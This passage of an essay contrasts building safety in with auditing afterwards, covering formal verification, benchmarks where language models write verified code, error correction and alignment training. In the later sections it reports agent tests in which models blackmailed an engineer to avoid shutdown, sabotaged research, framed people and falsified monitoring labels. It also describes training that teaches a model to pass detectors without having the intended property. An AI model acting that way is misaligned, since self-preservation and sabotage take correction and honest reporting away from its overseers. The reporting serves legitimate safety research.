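metres before it stops, so it can avoid the wall exactly when d is at least this large. Suppose d = 5 and v = 3. Keeping the speed would bring the cart to d = 2, where stopping takes 3 metres. It would not hit the wall yet, but it would two steps later, however hard it braked. Braking now leaves 3 metres and a stopping distance of 1, so the shield permits only braking.

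Most systems have no such formula. If the number of states is finite, software can start with all the non-failure states and repeatedly remove any state in which every action might lead outside the remaining set. The states left at the end are those from which the shield can always keep the system safe.

The guarantee holds only if the model covers the system's real behavior. If the cart's brakes are wet and lower the speed only every second step, the shield will act too late. A more cautious model would cover wet brakes but would also block useful actions on dry days. Computing the safe states also takes much more computation as state variables are added, because the number of combinations grows exponentially.

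### The system and the network inside it

Projection layers, self-correcting layers and shields correct the system but leave the network inside it faulty. A verifier would still find counterexamples in that network, and anyone who copied its weights into another product without the extra component would copy the fault too. An agent trained with a shield may also depend on it, because the agent did not encounter the failures that the shield prevents during training.

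With θ = 1 + e^φ, the model itself is guaranteed to satisfy the property. After training, the developer can calculate θ, discard φ and hand over an ordinary model that still satisfies it. The same is true of non-negative weights in a monotone network. But training θ or the weights directly afterwards would remove the guarantee, because nothing would keep them in the valid set.

The repairs that ReachECO makes to a controller likewise become part of it, so nothing has to intervene while the controller runs.

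### Deriving a program from its specification

In *A Constructive Approach to the Problem of Program Correctness* (1968), the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra proposed a similar change in how people write programs. He suggested controlling how programmers produce a program so that it is correct from the start, instead of proving it correct after it is finished. *Correct by construction* (2018) recounts that Dijkstra came to believe that only formally verified code could avert a looming "software crisis". Programmers found the only available proof method, Tony Hoare's, difficult to use in practice.

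The approach is now called correctness by construction. *X-by-Construction Meets AI* (ter Beek, Cleophas and colleagues, 2025) describes developers refining a specification into code step by step, then testing more to check the process than to find bugs. The paper adds that components learned from data make it difficult, perhaps impossible, to ensure a system's correctness at design time.

A derivation starts from a precondition, which the inputs must satisfy, and a postcondition, which the result must satisfy. Suppose a program must set m to the largest number in a list a of n numbers, indexed from 0. The precondition is n ≥ 1. The postcondition is that m is in the list and no number in the list exceeds m.

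The key step is to find an invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and after every round. Replacing the fixed length n in the postcondition with a variable i gives the invariant that m is the largest of the first i numbers. The rest of the program follows from this invariant.

1. Start: the invariant must hold before the loop. The largest of the first 1 number is that number, so set i = 1 and m = a[0]. This step needs the precondition, because an empty list has no a[0].
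2. Stop: when i = n, the invariant is the same as the postcondition. The loop should therefore run while i < n.
3. Progress: each round must bring i closer to n, so add 1 to i.
4. Repair the invariant: the first i + 1 numbers include one new number, a[i]. If it exceeds m, it is the new largest, so set m = a[i]. Otherwise m is still right.

```
i = 1
m = a[0]
while i < n:
    if a[i] > m:
        m = a[i]
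    i = i + 1
```

For the list 5, 3, 7, m is 5, then 5, then 7. The program also stops on every finite list, because n − i falls by 1 in each round.

*Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs* (Dijkstra, 1975) introduced a notation and a calculus for such derivations. A guarded command pairs an action with a condition under which it may run. Here, setting m = a[i] preserves the invariant whenever a[i] ≥ m, and leaving m unchanged preserves it whenever a[i] ≤ m. If the two numbers are equal, the computer may do either. The programmer calculates each condition from what the action must achieve, and so derives the comparisons in the code from the proof.

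### Defects and costs at Praxis

The best-known industrial results come from Praxis, a British company where Anthony Hall and colleagues combined formal specification, careful design and automatic code analysis. *Correctness by Construction*, on Hall's website, reports fewer than 0.1 defects per thousand lines of code, written at up to about 30 lines a day.

Praxis's showcase was Tokeneer, an identity-checking station built for the US National Security Agency. Barnes's *Experiences in the Industrial use of Formal Methods* describes how the engineers wrote the specification in Z, a mathematical notation, and refined it into a formal design. They then wrote the program in SPARK, a language designed for proof, and proved that it had no run-time errors (such as dividing by zero) and that the system had certain required properties.

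According to Visual Studio Magazine's *NSA posts secrets to writing secure code* (2008), three engineers wrote 10,000 lines of code in 260 person-days, or about 38 lines a day, and a later survey found no defects in it. At Praxis's usual defect rate, a program of this size would have fewer than one defect, so finding none is to be expected. A reader who examined a small part of the code for *A Look at Zero-Defect Code* (2008) was "not impressed".

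These figures show that a small team could build a real system this way at moderate cost. They come largely from people who had developed or sold the method, and they include no comparable team building the same system conventionally. The engineers were also specialists, working on software whose requirements they could write down precisely.

### Language models that write the proof too

Language models could reduce the need for specialists by writing both the code and its proof. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, and Verus verifies programs written in Rust. Both rely on an automatic solver, which the programmer helps by supplying invariants and other intermediate facts. In Lean, the author gives the whole proof, often with the help of automated tactics, and a small program called the kernel checks every step.

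*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) collects 12,504 formal specifications in the three languages. In one task, the model must add two binary numbers stored as lists. The specification requires the result to contain only zeros and ones and to equal the sum of the two inputs. For each task, the model writes both the code and the proof. It usually gets five attempts and receives the verifier's error messages after each failure. The software rejects attempts to cheat, such as assuming something false, which would let the model prove anything.

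Their headline success rates of 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean are the shares of tasks that at least one of nine models solved. The best single models did considerably worse, as the table below shows. Adding a natural-language description to the formal specification made no significant difference on the part of the benchmark where they tried it.

Later benchmarks differ in what the model has to write. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) uses an agent that revises its program after each verifier error. It tests the agent on DafnyBench, where the model only restores deleted proof annotations, and on 250 competition problems that require the code as well. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) asks models to write the specification too, starting from an English description. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan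 and colleagues, 2026) gives its system both the program and the statement to prove. Its hardest tasks use Rust programs translated automatically into Lean, so the proofs have to deal with details such as numbers too large for fixed-size integers.

| Study and tasks | Language | Model must write | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bursuc and colleagues | Dafny | Code, proof | 67.5% |
| Bursuc and colleagues | Verus | Code, proof | 30.9% |
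| Bursuc and colleagues | Lean | Code, proof | 17.9% |
| Breen and colleagues, DafnyBench | Dafny | Proof annotations | 92.7% |
| Breen and colleagues, competition problems | Dafny | Code, proof | 56.4% |
| Xie and colleagues | Verus | Specification, code, proof | 6.76% |
| Ganguly and colleagues, VERINA | Lean | Proof or refutation | 100% |
| Ganguly and colleagues, translated Rust | Lean | Proof | 52.7% |

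Proof writing has improved quickly. In 2025, the best proof rate reported with VERINA's release was 4.9%. By October 2026, Ganguly and colleagues' system, which uses Claude Fable 5 to direct many sub-agents, had resolved all 189 tasks. But "resolved" includes refutations, where the system proves that the given program does not meet the given specification. A refutation correctly shows that the task is faulty, but it does not produce a correct program. An earlier system from the company Harmonic resolved 183 tasks, but only 160 of those results were proofs.

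The system had 30 minutes to prove each statement about the translated Rust programs. It proved 84.1% of the statements about edge cases but only 31.0% of the explicit contracts, and its success rate fell from 66.7% on easy problems to 37.6% on hard ones.

Feedback from the verifier helps a lot. On the competition problems, GPT-5.5 solved 11.6% in a single attempt, while Breen and colleagues' agent solved 56.4% with up to 20 attempts. VeriContest remained difficult even with feedback. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.7 in a seven-agent system with a repair loop on the benchmark's LeetCode problems. The system succeeded in 7.79% of attempts, compared with 1.88% for the same model in Xie and colleagues' single-attempt test.

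Coding agents can also produce much larger verified programs when the specification and proof already exist. In *CompCert4Lean* (2026), parallel agents ported a verified C compiler to Lean in six weeks.

### A valid proof of the wrong specification

A verifier's acceptance rate can mislead, because a wrong program can satisfy a weak specification. Vempaty and colleagues give the example of a specification for finding the largest number in a list that requires only a non-negative result. A function that always returns 0 satisfies it, so the verifier accepts a valid proof, even though the largest number in the list 5, 3, 7 is 7. A wrong patch can pass weak tests in the same way.

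A specification can even be missing. Vempaty and colleagues reproduced an earlier method for writing Dafny programs, using Claude Opus 4.7. On a set of simple Python tasks, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the samples, but 94.7% of those had no postcondition. The example in the method's prompt had none either. It contained test results, which Dafny assumes during verification and checks only when the program runs. For the samples without a postcondition, the verifier had established that the programs stop and avoid certain errors, but not that they compute the right answer.

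Human-reviewed specifications have gaps too. One VeriContest problem asks for the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or −1 for both if the number is absent. The original postcondition also accepted impossible positions such as −9 and −8. Xie and colleagues found 60 incomplete postconditions by turning postconditions into small programs and running them on deliberately wrong answers. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions by hand and judged about 9% of the specifications too weak and another 15% poorly translated.

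CLEVER, a Lean benchmark with specifications written by people, had a much higher error rate. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) found arguable errors in 80 of its 161 reference specifications, and the benchmark's creators accepted every finding. CLEVER had counted a model's specification as correct only if the model could prove it equivalent to the reference. Under that rule, the best agent completed 59 tasks from start to finish, compared with one in the original study. On tasks where the starting material was sound, the best agent's success rate was 96.2%.

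A specification for real software may describe some functions correctly but omit the rest of the required behaviour. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) adds formal specifications to all the tasks of SWE-bench Verified. One task concerns a chart whose edges cut off part of the data, and the specification requires each edge to touch the furthest data point on that side. To remain manageable, the proofs cover a translation of the changed code and take stated facts about unchanged functions as given.

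Claude Opus 4.8 passed the hidden tests on 85.0% of the tasks without a specification. When it had to write its own specification and prove that its code met it, the rate hardly changed (83.8% to 85.6%, depending on the verifier). When it was given a correct specification, the rate rose to between 94.0% and 96.2%. Some of this gain may come from extra information, since the software that wrote the correct specifications had access to the developers' patch and the hidden tests. But telling the model only which functions and files to change raised the rate to just 88.2%.

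In a separate test, only 56% of the specifications the model wrote passed an audit by other language models. The most common fault, present in 42.5%, was leaving out some of the behaviour the task required. *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026) likewise finds that checking whether a generated specification covers the requirements reveals failures that verification alone can miss.

Specifications also often omit running time. Breen and colleagues compiled their verified competition programs to Python and ran the original tests. Of 75 verified solutions to easy problems, 32 passed, 39 were too slow and 4 used too much memory. Of 52 solutions to medium problems, only 6 passed. None gave a wrong answer. Because the specifications did not limit time or memory, the agent could choose slow methods that were easier to prove correct. Dafny's translation to Python also slowed the programs.

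Developers can test a specification before relying on it. Ma and colleagues required the original faulty code to fail verification, then introduced small errors into the correct code and checked that most of the altered versions failed too. Such tests can expose a weak specification, but Ma and colleagues acknowledge that nothing can formally guarantee that a specification matches what people meant in ordinary language.

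## Language models: changing behaviour after training and shaping it during training

Many of the properties people want from a language model, such as honesty, have no agreed formal specification, whereas a program has one, though it may have gaps. Whether an answer is honest depends on what the model has learned to treat as true, what the user already knows and what the answer leaves out. Nobody has a satisfaction function that turns these into a number, so a verifier has nothing to minimise. The provable repairs of toxic text avoided this problem only by using a classifier's score as the property.

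Developers therefore rely on samples. They write test scenarios, run the model on them, and ask people or another model to judge the responses. Like a falsifier, this method can find violations but cannot prove that there are none. It is less reliable than a falsifier because the judge may be wrong about whether a response is a violation.

A model that fails in a fraction p of situations passes 1,000 independent tests with probability (1 − p)^1000, which drops below 5% once p exceeds about 0.3%. Passing all 1,000 tests is therefore good evidence that the failure rate is below 0.3%, but a model that handles a million requests a day could still fail almost 3,000 times a day. The estimate also applies only to situations drawn in the same way as the tests. A developer who corrects the model has to confirm the correction with samples too. Training the model directly on a detector's output can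 teach it to pass the detector without having the property the detector is meant to check.

### Finding an error and fixing it

When a language model writes out its reasoning in steps, researchers can test separately whether it can find a mistake and whether it can fix one. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's model PaLM 2 had written for five simple tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically. For four of the tasks, people without special training marked the first mistake in each solution, and they agreed almost perfectly. GPT-4, the best of five models, gave the right location for only 52.9% of the solutions.

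To test whether PaLM 2 could correct a mistake, the researchers told it where the mistake was. The model kept the earlier steps, wrote a different version of the faulty one and continued from there. This corrected 18% to 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the task, compared with 5% to 22% when the model restarted from a random step. Knowing the location clearly helped, but most wrong answers stayed wrong.

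The procedure also changed up to 11% of the correct answers to wrong ones, and this loss matters more for a more accurate model. For a task about tracking shuffled objects, Tyen and colleagues calculate that the procedure would raise an accuracy of 50% to 68.6% but lower an accuracy of 99% to 92.8%.

Some models gain much less from being told where an error is. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, corrected 16.9% of wrong solutions when told only that they were wrong, and 19.9% when a detector also pointed out the most suspicious words.

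Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, gave models a correct reference solution to compare with a student's faulty one. The best model's accuracy at locating the first error rose from 54.9% to 64.1% on school-level problems, and from 42.5% to 49.7% on harder ones. With the same reference, most of the six models could rewrite the student's solution correctly, getting more than 93% right when people checked 90 of the rewritten solutions. This was an easy test of fixing because the reference contains the answer, but the same reference had helped them only a little in finding errors.

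A model's ability to solve a problem barely predicted whether it would locate the student's error. Qwen2.5-72B-Math, a model specialised in mathematics problems, was the worst at locating errors when it had a reference or a rewritten solution. When it rewrote a solution, it often left the student's first error in place and added wrong deductions later so that the final answer matched the reference. Such a rewrite resembles a plausible patch in software.

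### How the models of 2026 compare

Newer models still have trouble catching some kinds of error. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked mathematicians to judge 888 proofs written by models, then tested whether other models reached the same verdicts for sound reasons. They also measured how well each model could write proofs.

| Model | Undergraduate problems proved | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected for sound reasons |
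|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 64.5% | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.0% | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0% | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.5% | 82.5% | 66.9% | 51.5% |

Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the second-best proofs but accepted most of the invalid ones when checking proofs. GLM-5.2 was much weaker at writing proofs but much better at checking them. Kong and colleagues deliberately chose proofs that were hard to judge, keeping those on which a model's repeated verdicts had disagreed. They built their own automatic checker by training a model on about 2,000 expert judgements. They ran it eight times on each proof and accepted the proof only if all eight runs did.

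Models also differ as graders. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that human graders gave Claude Opus 4.6's proofs for the 2026 US mathematical olympiad 47.0% of the marks. GPT-5.4 gave the proofs the same mark, but Claude Opus 4.6 gave its own proofs 58.9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave them 66.1%.

Some errors are hard to locate because their effects appear in later steps. Suppose a solution assumes without justification that x is positive, and five steps later discards the root x = −2. The later step follows correctly from the assumption, so a checker that notices the missing root may flag that step instead of the assumption. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, therefore check each step twice, as a conclusion from what comes before and as a premise for what comes after. Locating the error incorrectly can also make the repair fail. *Structure Enables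 Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) points out that if a model restarts from a step after the true mistake, the part it keeps still contains that mistake.

In other settings, AI finds errors that experts have missed. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very difficult problems that mathematicians wrote and vetted. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) reports that an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. After a human review, the benchmark's owners revised 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports errors in 42% of the problems.

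*Learning Heterogeneous Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct recent test of both finding and correcting errors. GPT-6 Astra located 3,197 errors in failed attempts by two weaker models, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and wrote a minimal correction for each. Another OpenAI model audited 48 of the results and confirmed 87.5% of the locations and, where the location was confirmed, 78.6% of the corrections. The audit was small and had no human judges, and GPT-6 Astra worked only on attempts that had already failed. Under those conditions, finding an error is no longer clearly harder than correcting it.

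Correcting one step may not lead to a correct answer. Li and colleagues let the weaker models resume from just before an error, either on their own or with the corrected step supplied. The table covers errors that the models tended to repeat when asked about the faulty step alone.

| Model and questions | Cases | Right answers, unaided | Right answers, step corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, GPQA-Diamond | 41 | 17.1% | 41.5% |
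| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GPQA-Diamond | 22 | 4.5% | 27.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, Humanity's Last Exam | 272 | 5.1% | 5.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Humanity's Last Exam | 54 | 3.7% | 7.4% |

GPQA-Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions, on which both models normally score above 89%. On the harder Humanity's Last Exam they score 25% and 35%, so after one correction they usually make another mistake. The true gains on GPQA-Diamond could be much smaller or larger than those in the table, because the table's figures come from so few cases.

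Li and colleagues also trained small models to solve a search puzzle in which each step must state whether the model has reached a new position or one it has visited before. In 767 failed attempts, the first error was confusing the two. When the models resumed from that point, they succeeded 16.5% of the time without help, 44.5% when told only which label was right, and 45.4% when the whole step was corrected. Because there are only two labels, knowing that one is wrong is enough to identify the right one, just as a receiver that knows which bit has flipped can flip it back.

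*The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) still calls locating the error the limiting factor, citing work by Tyen and colleagues. That is a fair description of judging subtle proofs, but not of Humanity's Last Exam, where locating and correcting an error made little difference to the final answer.

### Training against a known failure

Correcting one answer leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the model can make the same mistake in its next conversation. Developers usually change the behaviour itself through post-training, the stage that follows pretraining on large amounts of text and turns the model into an assistant.

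In 2025, researchers placed models from several companies in fictional dilemmas as agents with access to tools such as email. Some of the models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute Claude 4's behaviour mainly to a gap in its safety training. Nearly all of that training had consisted of chats without tools, which had been sufficient while people used the models mostly for chat. They report that when Anthropic repeated its alignment training on a smaller scale, misaligned behaviour in the agent tests fell only slightly and soon levelled off.

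The researchers then tried several ways to repair Claude Sonnet 4. They measured how often it took the unethical option in three kinds of test, where it could commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Additional training | Amount of text | Unethical choices in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with responses that avoid the unethical option | 30 million tokens | 15% |
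| Similar dilemmas, with responses that also reason about ethics | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

Training on the 30-million-token set without added reasoning removed only about a third of the failures, even though every response in it did the right thing in a situation much like the tests. To get responses with reasons, the researchers gave the model extra instructions as it wrote, such as to think carefully about its role and to reject deception, then deleted these instructions before training. The comparison between responses with and without reasons is reasonably fair, because the dilemmas were similar and the results held when the researchers cut several of the sets to 8,000 examples each.

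In the advice examples, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only discusses it, so they look much less like the tests. A small amount of later training can therefore repair a serious failure, at least as far as these tests can measure it. But the advice examples also differed from the others in quality, because Claude had rewritten each response to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should behave. Without that rewriting, the rate of unethical choices was 19%. The experiment therefore does not show how much of the benefit came from training on examples unlike the tests and how much came from better responses.

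Training on cases close to the tests can also make the tests less informative. Suppose the output of the one-parameter model f(x) = θ − x must not be negative, and all the tests use inputs between 0 and 0.5. At θ = 0, the tests reveal the fault. Once training on them has raised θ to 0.5, the model passes them all, but it still fails on inputs above 0.5, and the developer no longer has a test that reveals this.

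Kutasov and colleagues similarly found that training on dilemmas like those in the tests reduced the measured failures but did not improve results on a broader automated audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests, but in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on those dilemmas. Among the experimental models, the one trained on advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour in the broader audit.

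More varied training situations also helped. The researchers added descriptions of tools that the model never needed, and more varied background instructions, to existing chat-based safety exercises, without changing the users' requests. Reinforcement learning then reduced failures in the agent tests slightly faster.

Claude Opus 4.5 made no unethical choices in the original agent tests, but its developers say this does not guarantee safety in other situations. A few months later, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reported four further kinds of failure in frontier models acting as agents: sabotaging code, assisting fraud, falsifying labels meant for monitoring AI, and coaching whistleblowers. The cases involve models from several developers, so they do not measure how well Anthropic's repair worked, but they show that a test for blackmail can miss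 other kinds of failure.

### Filtering knowledge out or suppressing it later

Developers can also try to keep a model from learning something in the first place. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this with biological knowledge that someone might misuse. They used harmless questions as a proxy for measuring dangerous knowledge.

The researchers trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. For the most strictly filtered model, they removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, or 8.4% of the pretraining documents. A less strict version used a classifier in the last stage of training to restore documents that the list had wrongly caught. The filtered models were trained on the same total amount of text as the unfiltered one, and their general abilities did not noticeably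 suffer.

The researchers compared filtering with circuit breaking, a form of unlearning that they applied to the finished, unfiltered model. Circuit breaking trains small additions to the weights so that the model's internal activity changes for text on an unwanted topic but stays the same for other text. The two did about equally well in ordinary tests, with circuit breaking slightly better when the model could see four possible answers and filtering slightly better when the model had to judge each answer separately.

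Circuit breaking soon stopped working after further training, even on ordinary encyclopedia text, which had no effect on the filtered models. The filtered models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of relevant biology text. That is more than ten times as much as the unlearning methods withstood, though O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that it is not a large amount in absolute terms.

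This is one of the fairer comparisons between prevention and later correction, because the models had the same design and faced the same tests. Filtering the text took less than 1% of the computing power used in training, but a developer who already has a finished model would have to pretrain a new one, whereas circuit breaking can start from the finished model. The result covers only one family of unlearning methods, one subject and models far smaller than today's leading ones.

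Filtering does not stop a model from using information that appears in its prompt. Circuit breaking helped with this, and the two methods together gave the broadest protection, but no combination withstood every attack the researchers tried. Anthropic has since studied another way to control knowledge during pretraining, which confines sensitive knowledge to separate modules within a language model that the developer can switch on or off.

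Filtering training data can remove knowledge, but it may not prevent harmful behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained on text without toxic material, and found that they were not consistently harder to turn towards harmful behaviour than unfiltered models. They suggest that a scientific fact comes from a small number of documents, so removing those documents removes the fact. Rudeness or willingness to help with a harmful request doesn't depend on such precise information, and a model may even need examples of bad behaviour to learn to avoid it. This explanation is a hypothesis, but it fits both sets of results.

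### Adding good examples during pretraining

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested how writing about AI in the training data affects a model's own behaviour. They trained models of the same size and varied only the documents about AI. One model trained on ordinary text, which includes plenty of fiction and research about dangerous machines. For another, they removed most writing about AI. For two more, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, that showed AI systems choosing either well or badly in high-stakes situations.

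The researchers then gave each model thousands of short scenarios, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. They had written documents to match some of the scenarios but not others.

| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, scenarios with matching documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most writing about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
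| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, but O'Brien and colleagues found the reverse for biological knowledge. When they also trained a filtered model on documents with false biology, its score on the biology questions often rose.

The effect persisted after post-training. All four models were trained on the same 2.15 million example conversations and then on 270,000 pairs of better and worse responses. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model then chose the misaligned option 34% of the time, while the model trained with the aligned documents chose it 9% of the time. The added documents lowered average scores on seven tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points.

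The experiment compares the four models fairly with one another, but it does not compare pretraining fairly with post-training. The aligned documents dealt with the same risks as the tests, such as deception and power-seeking, while the safety examples in post-training mostly dealt with toxic text and requests for dangerous help. Tice and colleagues point out this mismatch. Kutasov and colleagues' advice examples suggest that post-training aimed at the right problem can do much better.

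Adding aligned documents only at the end of pretraining also worked nearly as well as including them throughout. Models that saw the documents throughout pretraining made misaligned choices 13.2% of the time after post-training. Models that saw them only in an extra billion tokens at the end did so 15.2% of the time, with about a tenth as many synthetic documents. A developer could therefore add the documents to an existing model instead of repeating pretraining.

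It is unclear why the model trained on extra documents about misaligned AI was better aligned after post-training than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in later training. They could do only one training run of each kind, so they could not measure how much the results vary by chance.

Kutasov and colleagues trained larger models on similar documents between pretraining and post-training. Some explained Claude's constitution, and others were stories about admirable AI characters. Few concerned blackmail. With a large enough collection, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The researchers also turned sets of documents into chats with the same content. Models trained on the documents remembered the constitution better than models trained on the chats, but the difference was small on open-ended questions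 about values.

To find out whether the benefit would last, the researchers prepared four versions of a smaller model, three of them trained on the constitution documents, and gave all four the same reinforcement learning. The versions trained on the documents kept their advantage. Neither this study nor Tice and colleagues' main experiments compared a model given the aligned documents before post-training with one given the same documents afterwards, which would be the fairest test of whether earlier is better.

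### Preventing side effects of training

Training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in general, which is called emergent misalignment. For example, a model that learns to write insecure code may also start giving harmful advice on unrelated subjects. Tice and colleagues tried to prevent this by including aligned documents in pretraining, without success. They name two later methods, inoculation prompting and activation steering, as the best available defences.

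Inoculation prompting adds an explicit request for the bad behaviour to the training examples. If every example of insecure code follows a request for insecure code, the model can learn to write it on request without changing what it does otherwise. When the developer leaves out the request after training, the bad behaviour should mostly disappear.

Kutasov and colleagues reversed this arrangement. During training, they placed an instruction to stop at nothing before well-behaved responses, so the model had to learn to behave well despite the instruction. They report that its rate of misaligned behaviour fell further than it did when they trained without the instruction.

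Activation steering changes a model's internal activity instead of its instructions. Researchers first find a persona vector, a direction in that activity that corresponds to a trait such as malice. In preventative steering, they push the activity in that direction during training and stop afterwards. Because the push already supplies the trait that the training examples would otherwise teach, training tends to build less of it into the weights.

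Both methods act while the model learns from the problematic examples, whereas aligned pretraining tries to prepare the model beforehand. The evidence for the two defences comes from separate studies, so the failure of aligned pretraining in Tice and colleagues' experiment does not provide a like-for-like comparison of all three.

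## The case for building guarantees in, and the case for auditing

Developers who filter training data or add good examples during pretraining act before a fault takes hold, but they still have to test the finished model to find out whether it worked. An audit is an examination of a finished model for bad properties, by testing, by inspection or both. Some researchers think developers rely on audits too heavily and should build systems whose safety follows from the way they are made. Their argument has four premises:

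1. An audit finds only what it looks for.
2. Finding a fault does not supply a remedy.
3. A repair can disturb behaviour that earlier tests or proofs had established.
4. Once a model exists, cost and competition favour releasing it with partial fixes.

If all four hold, developers who build first and audit later will tend to release models with known faults as well as undiscovered ones.

### What an audit can miss

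In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) defend the first premise with the example of ChatGPT. Testers examined it for months before its release, but users got around its safeguards within a day. Attackers may be better than testers at searching for failures, and a model might detect features found only in tests and behave well only when they are present.

Testing can still support a quantitative claim. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a car that drives a million miles without a test driver intervening, which suggests a failure rate below one in a million miles. At 95% confidence, the upper limit on that rate is about three failures per million miles. Redundancy can lower the rate further. If two detectors each miss one obstacle in 1,000, and their misses are independent, both miss only one obstacle in a million.

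These estimates hold only while conditions stay the same. Other drivers may become more aggressive once they are used to autonomous cars, and fog may make both detectors fail at once. A proof does not depend on a sample. It too covers only the property someone chose, but it has the advantage that its scope is written down.

### From a finding to a remedy

The second premise fits Project Glasswing, where most of the vulnerabilities reported to maintainers were still unpatched in November 2026. But companies that owned their software fixed hundreds of flaws within weeks, which suggests that a good report often contains most of what a repairer needs. That objection is largely right for ordinary bugs but weaker for neural networks, where nobody can point to the faulty line.

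Rohlf (2026), writing for Anthropic's Frontier Red Team in *Using Claude to reduce the attack surface of code*, gives a different reason not to rely on individual repairs, even quick ones, which is that fixing a critical vulnerability gives no information about those that remain. Rohlf proposes reducing the attack surface, meaning the code an attacker can reach. A flaw that outsiders cannot reach does less harm, even if the defender doesn't know about it.

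The same approach works on f(x) = θ − x. With θ = 0.5, the model violates f(x) ≥ 0 for every input above 0.5. If the application needs only inputs up to 0.4, a check that rejects larger ones prevents every violation without anyone changing θ or finding a counterexample.

Anthropic used Claude to look for unnecessary exposure in 25 open-source projects, which have more than 17,000 configuration options according to TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues*. Help Net Security's *Anthropic finds 94 cases where open-source projects drop security controls without warning* (2026) reports that the search found 493 issues. They included 162 combinations of security settings that the software accepted without explaining their joint effect, and 94 of these silently disabled a protection. In four projects, for example, an administrator could block a computer by name,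 but another setting stopped the server from looking up names. The server then compared the blocked name with a numerical address, found no match and accepted the connection.

In OpenSSH, which provides secure remote access, Claude found about 4,500 lines of experimental cryptographic code that anyone could reach before logging in, even if the administrator had excluded the algorithm. Version 10.5 moved the check for excluded algorithms ahead of that code. Claude then found two gaps in that fix, and version 10.6 closed them. Together, the changes reduced the amount of code reachable before login in a default build by about a fifth.

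*Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the security researcher Halvar Flake, who calls attack surface reduction the one thing that reliably works. But it helps only with code the application does not need, and the first attempt on OpenSSH left gaps that took a further audit to find. The nearest equivalent for a language model is to deny an agent any tool its task does not require.

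### Repairs that undo assurances, and the pressure to release

Drawdown in repaired networks and the need to verify a changed network again both support the third premise. But some repairs provably don't change the network's outputs on distant inputs, and the old model's proofs don't carry over to a model built from scratch. A system that was correct from the start will also have to be changed when its requirements change.

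Proponents reply that rechecking should be part of every change. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's 2026 plan for a British research programme, describes a database for programs, specifications and proofs that could require a proof before accepting a change and would recheck only what the change affects. This could work well for software, but developers of language models have no comparable proofs, so they have to repeat their tests.

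For the fourth premise, Fortune (2026) quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who said in 2025 that companies were putting a lot of resources into AI agents because "that's where they can make the fast buck". He called the pressure to automate work irresistible.

Competitive pressure starts before a model exists, though. A developer who insists on a guarantee must pay for it before earning anything, while a rival can release a model and fix it later. If competition leads companies to skip repairs, it could even more easily lead them to avoid a slower and more expensive way of building models. The fourth premise is therefore a stronger argument for a rule that binds every developer than for any particular technique.

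### Making AI safe or making safe AI

In *AI*, a talk to safety researchers, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2024) proposes such a rule. He considers the phrase "making AI safe" a conceptual trap because it assumes that AI systems arrive finished, like an alien spaceship, and that somebody must then make them harmless. He wants developers to make safe AI instead, and says that if they did it properly, they would not need to test the result.

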